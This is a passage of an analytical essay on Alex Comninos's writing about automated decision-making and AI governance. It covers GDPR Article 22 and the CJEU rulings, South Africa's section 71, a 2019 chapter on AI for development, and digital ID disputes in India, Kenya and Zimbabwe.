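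In the example, the clerk's signature no longer protects the credit agency, because nobody there reviewed the score. The ruling's effect on the bank is less clear, because the Court did not specify how much a clerk must do before the bank's own decision counts as human. The Court also did not ban credit scoring. It sent the case back for a German court to decide whether an exemption in German law applied, according to the South African law firm Michalsons.

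The second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, was about what people are entitled to know. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

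This is much closer to the broad reading, though it may burden companies less than Comninos and Konzett expected. A company does not have to disclose its whole system to tell the woman that she would have scored 610 without the unpaid bill. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind. The book cites their paper when it describes the strict reading, but does not take up the proposal.

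The authors' warning about money also has some support. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or poor reviews, and permanently removed some whose reviews stayed poor. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and Gore-Langton reports that its current policies include human review.

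The fine does not show whether the strict reading was a bad risk for most companies. The Dutch authority found that Uber's decisions were fully automated, so the case did not depend on the role of a clerk who signs every decision. Many smaller firms may have saved money since 2018 by explaining little, without ever being investigated.

Lawmakers have moved towards looser rules. In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, according to Rijo. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made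 it, according to the law firm bpv Grigorescu. The bank in the example might then have no reason to keep its clerk.

None of this was EU law by late 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Even if the Commission's change to Article 22 is adopted, money spent on explanations would not be wasted. The Commission's proposal relaxes the general duty to inform people about the use of their data, but bpv Grigorescu notes that this does not apply where a company uses the data for automated decisions.

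### Why they prefer "system transparency"

Campaigners often ask for "algorithmic transparency", meaning openness about the rules or model that produces a result. Comninos and Konzett call the term misleading and inaccurate. They propose system transparency instead, the ability to explain why a whole system, including its software, data and people, reached a decision. The system also includes outside suppliers, who may provide components or the platform it runs on.

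In the loan example, the agency could publish its formula without revealing the mistake over the phone bill, the bank's choice of 600 as the cut-off, or the clerk's habit of approving every refusal. Someone who wants to challenge the decision needs to know about all three. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports the authors on this point, since the Court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. But the Court asked for information that the person can understand, not an account of everyone who built and ran the system.

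Taking this wider view, Comninos and Konzett look for bias in more than the prejudices of individual engineers. The price and availability of data also affect what a system learns. A lender might train its software on whatever records it can buy cheaply, even if they contain little about people without bank accounts. Comninos and Konzett also argue that software can comply with the law but cannot be just, because justice is a human ideal. This puts the responsibility on people, although compliance is a low standard where the law is weak.

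FABRICS argues that making systems transparent is likely to be expensive and may never be fully achieved. Most software is a "black box" because its owner keeps the code secret or makes it hard to read. Even open code may be too disorganised for its operators to follow. Banks and electricity grids still rely on programs up to 50 years old, written in languages that fewer and fewer engineers know. Companies reward engineers for finishing quickly, and the engineers move on when a project ends.

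A company could record each step as the system makes a decision, or investigate the decision afterwards. For the first method, FABRICS describes a possible public database of the steps behind each decision, secured by a distributed ledger, which is a shared record that is hard to alter. Someone would have to pay to run the database. Investigation needs less technology but a lot of skilled labour, because engineers have to trace faults or work out what undocumented code does. FABRICS says the question of who pays will become very important, but does not answer it.

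The authors do not discuss another problem with the database. A public and permanent record of why a bank refused a loan could expose the borrower, even without her name. It would also conflict with their advice to collect and keep as little personal data as possible. They present the database as something for "an ideal world". An access-controlled log at the bank or agency would be safer.

### Signs, cameras and machine-readable law

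Comninos and Konzett make three practical proposals, the simplest of which is a warning sign for AI. Standard hazard signs warn people of dangers whatever language they speak, and the authors found no equivalent for AI. Their sign would tell people that an automated decision-making system is in use, whether it processes personal information, whether humans can explain its algorithms, and where to find its privacy policy. In the announcement of *FABRICS*, Comninos and Konzett (2018) call the signs "a basis for activism", so the signs are meant for campaigners as well as manufacturers.

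The sign would help most where people do not expect software to be judging them, such as in front of a camera in a public square. But FABRICS itself says that AI was already part of almost all relevant business and government software in 2018, so a sign on all of it would soon mean very little. The sign also gives people no way to refuse, and a borrower who sees one at every bank still needs a loan. Requiring a sign only for decisions with serious effects would avoid some of these problems.

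The second proposal is to remove personal data at the point of capture. FABRICS illustrates this with design fiction, an invented device that suggests how a future society might work. An official called Omega operates a camera with three parts. One takes the picture, another analyses it and removes whatever could identify a person, and the last encrypts the result and sends it on, so no central server receives the original faces. This is an example of privacy by design, in which engineers build in protection from the start. FABRICS traces the approach to Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario.

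It would work well for a camera that counts pedestrians but not for the loan, because the bank has to know whose application it is considering. It can also make decisions harder to explain, since nobody can check a disputed result against an original the device has deleted. FABRICS calls for both less data and better explanations but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

Finally, Comninos and Konzett propose a layer of software containing machine-readable laws and international agreements. It would track where data came from, where it is stored and where it is going, and apply the rules of each place. They think this is manageable because many countries have based their data protection laws on the GDPR or the EU directive that came before it.

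Such a layer could apply clear rules, such as using the British provisions for a customer in Leeds and Article 22 for one in Lyon. It could not decide whether a clerk's review was meaningful or whether a bank drew "strongly" on a score. The strict and broad readings are based on the same text, so a programmer would have to choose one before writing the rule. A company could then present the programmer's legal opinion as a machine's neutral output.

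### South Africa's section 71

Comninos and Konzett argue almost entirely from European law, though they note that more than 100 countries and territories had data protection or privacy laws by 2018. The book does not discuss South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, which parliament passed in 2013. Section 71 of the Act, the closest equivalent to Article 22, took effect only in July 2020.

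| | GDPR, Article 22 | South African Act, section 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated, with legal consequences or a substantial effect, where the processing is meant to profile the person |
| Exemptions | Contract, law or explicit consent | Contract, law or a code of conduct, but not consent |
| Safeguards under the contract exemption | Human intervention, a chance to put one's side and a chance to contest the decision | A chance to make representations, with enough information about the underlying logic to do so |
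| Largest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | R10 million |

If the bank in the example were in Johannesburg, section 71 would serve the applicant well in some respects. It lists creditworthiness among the things a profile may cover. Because the bank refused the loan, it could use the contract exemption only if it let her respond and told her enough about the logic behind the decision to do so. The binding text itself links explanation and reply, whereas Europeans had to assemble that link from several articles. But section 71 does not expressly require a human to consider her response. It also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the bank could still argue that its clerk's involvement puts the decision outside the section. A South African court may take SCHUFA into account but does not have to follow it.

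The authors' financial argument is weaker in South Africa. The largest fine is tiny compared with Uber's, and the regulator can generally impose one only for an offence, such as ignoring its order to comply. People can also sue for damages, though few could afford to over a small loan. A purely local company therefore has less to fear from the strict reading, but one that offers services to people in the EU has to follow the GDPR anyway.

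South Africans also have a right to reasons for some decisions, whether or not a computer made them. Under the National Credit Act, anyone refused credit can ask the lender for the dominant reason in writing. The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act gives people a similar right for many government decisions, which could include a refusal based on a digital ID record. Neither law helps a ride-hailing driver in Cape Town whose account the platform has closed. If the driver is not legally an employee, section 71 may be the best protection, but the platform could try to avoid it by having someone sign off on the software's decision.

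## AI, development and digital identity in the global South, from 2019

FABRICS was mostly about European law, but in 2019 Comninos turned to countries where the law was often weaker and the software might come from a foreign company. That year GISWatch, which had already published his work on the Arab Spring and on encryption, chose AI as its theme. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2019) has 40 country reports, three regional reports and eight thematic chapters, with a focus on the Global South.

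Comninos sat on the edition's nine-member advisory committee and co-wrote a thematic chapter, *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development* (2019), with Emily Shobana Muller of Imperial College London and Grace Mutung'u of the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology at Strathmore University in Kenya. They do not say who wrote which part, so the chapter's arguments belong to all three.

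### Benefits and harms, goal by goal

The chapter is about AI for development, the use of AI to pursue goals such as health, food security and education in poorer countries. The authors organise their examples around the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that the UN General Assembly set for 2030. For each goal they list ways AI could help and ways it could do harm. The table gives four pairs of these possible benefits and harms.

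| Goal | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No poverty | Software predicts whether people with no credit history can repay a loan | States and others use digital ID to watch people in real time |
| Zero hunger | Software helps to identify crop diseases, and sensors monitor the soil | Smallholders who cannot afford the technology fall further behind |
| Good health | Chatbots help clinics communicate with patients, as on South Africa's MomConnect service for mothers | Clinics use AI without safeguards for patients' information |
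| Life below water | Global Fishing Watch tracks overfishing and human trafficking at sea | Oil and gas companies use AI for underwater drilling |

This layout usefully corrects advertising that mentions only benefits. But several of the pairs match a benefit of one technology with a harm from another. Software that tracks fishing boats does not help anyone drill for oil, so that pair is little use to a government deciding whether to fund the software. The pair on hunger is more helpful, because the same sensors could raise harvests and widen the gap between rich and poor farmers, and a ministry could respond with subsidies. The paper does not estimate how likely or large any of these effects are, and it describes many of the benefits only as things AI "can" do.

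### Company data and national statistics

Governments plan schools and clinics using national statistics, which come from censuses and household surveys. These are expensive, and survey teams may struggle to reach places without good transport. Mobile operators and social media companies, meanwhile, constantly collect data about their customers. Comninos and his co-authors, following the scholars Linnet Taylor and Dennis Broeders, argue that this data is changing who has power in development. Donors used to work with a country's own statistical office, but they can now often get cheaper substitute data from a company. Companies that expand into poorer countries to sell digital services therefore end up taking part in development as well.

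The company's data may also misrepresent the population. Taylor and Broeders call such alternative pictures of the population "data doubles" because they exist alongside the official statistics. According to a note in the chapter, international figures on mobile phone use often count inactive SIM cards and fail to account for the many people who own several.

Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, of whom 500 own two SIM cards each and 500 have no phone. The operators would report 1,000 subscriptions, or one per adult. A health ministry that relied on this figure might send vaccination reminders by text and miss half the adults. Comninos raised a similar concern in 2011, when he warned that online posts did not necessarily represent the views of protesters in Egypt or Tunisia.

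Official statistics miss people too, and last month's phone records may be a better guide than a ten-year-old census. The paper acknowledges that surveys are hard to run, lists phone records among the ways to map poverty, and recommends checking company data against household surveys. In the imaginary district, even a small survey would reveal the missing phones. The claim about power has less support, because the paper names no donor that replaced a survey with company data and no company that used its data to change a policy.

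### Three digital ID cases

A digital ID is a state identity system that links a person to a digital record, often through fingerprints, face or iris. The chapter on AI covers digital ID because image recognition software helps match a body to a record. It begins with the arguments in favour. In low-income countries, almost 40% of people over 15 have no ID, and the poorest are the least likely to have one. Without ID, people find it hard to get government services or enrol their children in school, and may have trouble finding work or borrowing money. One of the UN's targets is legal identity for everyone by 2030.

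India's Aadhaar system gives residents a number linked to their biometric data, and many welfare schemes depend on it. If a scanner fails to recognise a labourer's worn fingerprints, the labourer may go without food rations. The chapter also connects Aadhaar to the National Register of Citizens in the state of Assam, which could exclude more than 1.9 million people. To get onto the register, people had to show that they or an ancestor were on an electoral roll from before 1971. According to the chapter, only people on this register can get an Aadhaar number.

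That is wrong as a general statement. Indian law based eligibility for Aadhaar on residence, not citizenship, and the register covered only Assam. The paper also repeats a 2015 description of Aadhaar as having little legal framework, although India's parliament had passed a law on it in 2016. People left off the register in Assam could still lose their citizenship, but a rule about old documents caused their exclusion, and it would have excluded the same people if clerks had applied it on paper.

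In Kenya the government planned a central database, a unique number for each person and a card that people would have to carry to use public services. It called the number Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". The law allowed officials to record fingerprints, irises, voices and earlobe shape. The authors were most worried about the Nubian, Shona and Makonde communities, whose members already had to undergo long vetting to get identity documents. If a digital ID became the only way to prove citizenship, they would face the same discrimination under the new system. Huduma Namba also recorded ethnicity, which concerned many Kenyans because of the country's recent history.

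The last case is Zimbabwe. The authors write that, under an agreement with China, the government shared its national ID database with CloudWalk, a Chinese company that used it to train facial recognition software. They rely on press reports and do not say how many records were involved. Zimbabwe enacted a data protection law only in December 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID*. A later law can do little for people whose faces a company has already used, because they cannot change their faces as they would a password.

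### Data protection first, and the cost of waiting

Comninos and his co-authors conclude that, "where possible", governments should have formal rules on privacy and data protection before they introduce digital ID. They write that "there need not be any tension" between data protection and development, and they reject the view that such rules are a luxury poor countries must put off. They also want regulators to have the capacity to enforce the rules.

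An obvious objection is that delay also harms people. A mother who cannot enrol her child without a document may not want to wait three years for parliament to pass a privacy law. The authors' own figures support this objection, since the poorest people are most likely to be waiting. The words "where possible" leave room for exceptions, but the authors do not say what would justify one.

Events in Kenya tested their advice. The country's Data Protection Act came into force on 25 November 2019, eight months after mass registration for Huduma Namba had begun. Campaigners had already gone to court. According to *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence for the challengers, the High Court ruled in January 2020 that the state could collect biometric data but that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was "intrusive and unnecessary".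 The judges also ordered the government to stop until it had comprehensive rules for the system.

Ministers announced the rollout of the cards in November 2020. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional law, objected that the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks a system poses to people and how to reduce them. The new Act requires one when the risks are high. In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), the High Court of Kenya quashed the rollout and ordered an assessment. The judge applied the Act to data collected before it came into force, reasoning that the constitution already protected privacy. By the time of the ruling, the government had spent 10 billion shillings (about US$90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment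 completed*.

Kenya's government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, which combines a personal number, a chip card, a digital ID and a master population register. In December 2023 the High Court halted Maisha Namba too, again for lack of an impact assessment, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports. When a judge lifted the order in February 2024, 600,000 applications for new or replacement cards were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. The court stopped the system again in July and let it restart in August, while a challenge to its constitutionality continued.

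For those applicants, data protection was in real tension with access to services. But the government could probably have avoided much of the delay by doing the assessment first, as the court had ordered for Huduma Namba in 2021. An assessment would also have cost far less than 10 billion shillings. This supports the chapter's advice, with the correction that having rules in place was not enough. Kenya had a data protection law before it launched Maisha Namba, but officials still skipped a step that the law required, and campaigners and judges had to enforce it.

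Diarra (2026) reported in July, in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, that Kenya was still rolling out the system despite objections over data protection. In October the government planned to link birth registration to Maisha Namba numbers, according to Macdonald (2026), in *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*. This could bring the UN's target closer, because a child would have a legal identity from birth, but a mistake made at the hospital could also stay in a person's records for life.

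Such mistakes have already happened in Kenya. In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled in favour of Kenyan Somalis whom official records wrongly listed as refugees. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people were affected and could not open a bank account, get a driving licence or receive government benefits. Both sides of the argument can use this case. It is evidence of how much people suffer without recognised ID, but the trouble came from errors in a state database that people could not easily get corrected, and faster registration would not have fixed those errors.

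### More radical chapters in the same volume

Comninos and his co-authors accept that AI can help development and want laws, trained people and consultation to make it safe. Other contributors to the 2019 edition thought this kind of approach did not address the main problem.

In *Radicalising the AI governance agenda* (2019), Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change argue that debates on AI and human rights concentrate on bias and privacy while ignoring who owns the data. A few transnational companies hold most of what they call "intelligence capital", the knowledge that firms extract from data and use to outcompete others. However many programmers a poor country trains, they will have little to work with if the data is on a foreign company's servers.

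Gurumurthy and Chami therefore want countries to have sovereignty over data as part of their right to development. A government could restrict the transfer of data abroad and make companies give up exclusive control of data that matters to the nation. They also want binding international rules, because most governments in the Global South are too weak to discipline a large platform alone.

They identify a gap in the reformist position. A mobile operator could follow every data protection rule, have its customers' consent, and still be the only organisation that knows how people in a country move and spend. Comninos and his co-authors describe this concentration of power, but their main remedy is data protection, which does not require the operator to share anything.

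Data sovereignty is also risky, as the Zimbabwean case shows. The state there controlled the data and, according to the chapter, chose to give it to a foreign company. Huduma Namba was also a state project. Gurumurthy and Chami do say that governments must balance control of data against the rights of the people it describes. But without a law that citizens can enforce against their own government, data sovereignty could give officials more data to misuse. The two chapters would be more useful read together.

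Paz Peña, an independent consultant, and Joana Varon of the group Coding Rights begin *Decolonising AI* (2019) with a system that the Argentine province of Salta used to predict teenage pregnancy. It used data on 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, disability and whether their home had hot water. Salta's governor said the technology could identify, years ahead, a girl who was "86% predestined" to become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found statistical errors that had exaggerated the results, but the province kept using the system and others adopted it.

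Peña and Varon ask whether anyone should draw conclusions from such a database. They object that it contained no boys or men and so put the responsibility for pregnancy on girls. They see the project as part of a longer history of colonialism and capitalism, in which powerful people treat the poor as material to measure and manage. They propose a "transfeminist" approach that goes "beyond even a human rights framework" and judges a technology by values such as consent, autonomy and social justice. To work out those values, they run workshops where people play a game about imagined futures.

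Better data protection would not fully answer Peña and Varon's objection. The province of Salta could have corrected the statistics, secured the database and still singled out poor girls. Comninos and his co-authors come closest to this objection when they ask for the people most affected to take part "from the beginning" and warn against copying solutions from one country to another. Privacy International points out that an impact assessment could also lead a government to abandon a project. But that would happen only if the assessors were free to recommend it, and a workshop game gives a ministry even less guidance on when to stop. Peña and Varon are more convincing about what was wrong in Salta than about how governments should decide future cases.

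### His later work on AI

With Concettina Cassa, Comninos also co-coordinated a group on connected devices, big data and AI at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, according to the group's final report, *Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They moderated its session in November 2019, where participants discussed examples from several countries, including research in Mozambique on using these technologies to deal with cyclones, as Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019) records.

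The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF2019 Best Practice Forum on IoT, Big Data, AI* describes a group that looked for ways to build "justified trust" in these technologies and encourage their use on social problems. The data issues it lists overlap with the chapter's concerns and include privacy, data ownership and unequal access to data. The group's aim of encouraging use is more favourable to AI than the chapter's tone. Membership was open and many people contributed, so the report is poor evidence of what Comninos thought.

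There is little record of his AI work after the group's January 2020 report and the contact tracing brief he co-wrote that year, though he may well have published more since.

### African AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Others have since taken African AI policy in directions that the 2019 chapter did not. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which produced a study of AI in 2025, works under a charter that gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a right to development. Such collective rights are closer to what Gurumurthy and Chami wanted than to data protection law, which mainly protects individuals. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI safety institute and tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages. Comninos and his co-authors called for regulation and local expertise, but did not propose a public body to test AI models.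 In 2019 they were concerned mostly with systems that governments and companies built for a particular purpose. People across Africa can now use general chatbots that nobody designed for their country.

South Africa still had no final national AI policy in late November 2026. The cabinet had approved a draft, which the government published on 10 April for two months of public comment. The news site News24 then found that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. SAnews, the government's news agency, reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April after officials confirmed that some sources were fictitious. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the false references to AI. If so, the officials who approved the draft failed in the role of human gatekeeper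 that Comninos and Konzett had relied on in 2018.

Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reports that a new draft should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reports that in November the officials rewriting it told parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief its members. The committee is considering a separate AI Act. This is a poor start by the chapter's standard of including affected people from the beginning, although experts may need some time alone to repair a discredited text. An Act could give people rights they can enforce in court, which a policy does not do by itself. For now, South Africans who want to challenge an automated decision depend mainly on section 71 and the older laws on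 credit and administrative decisions.
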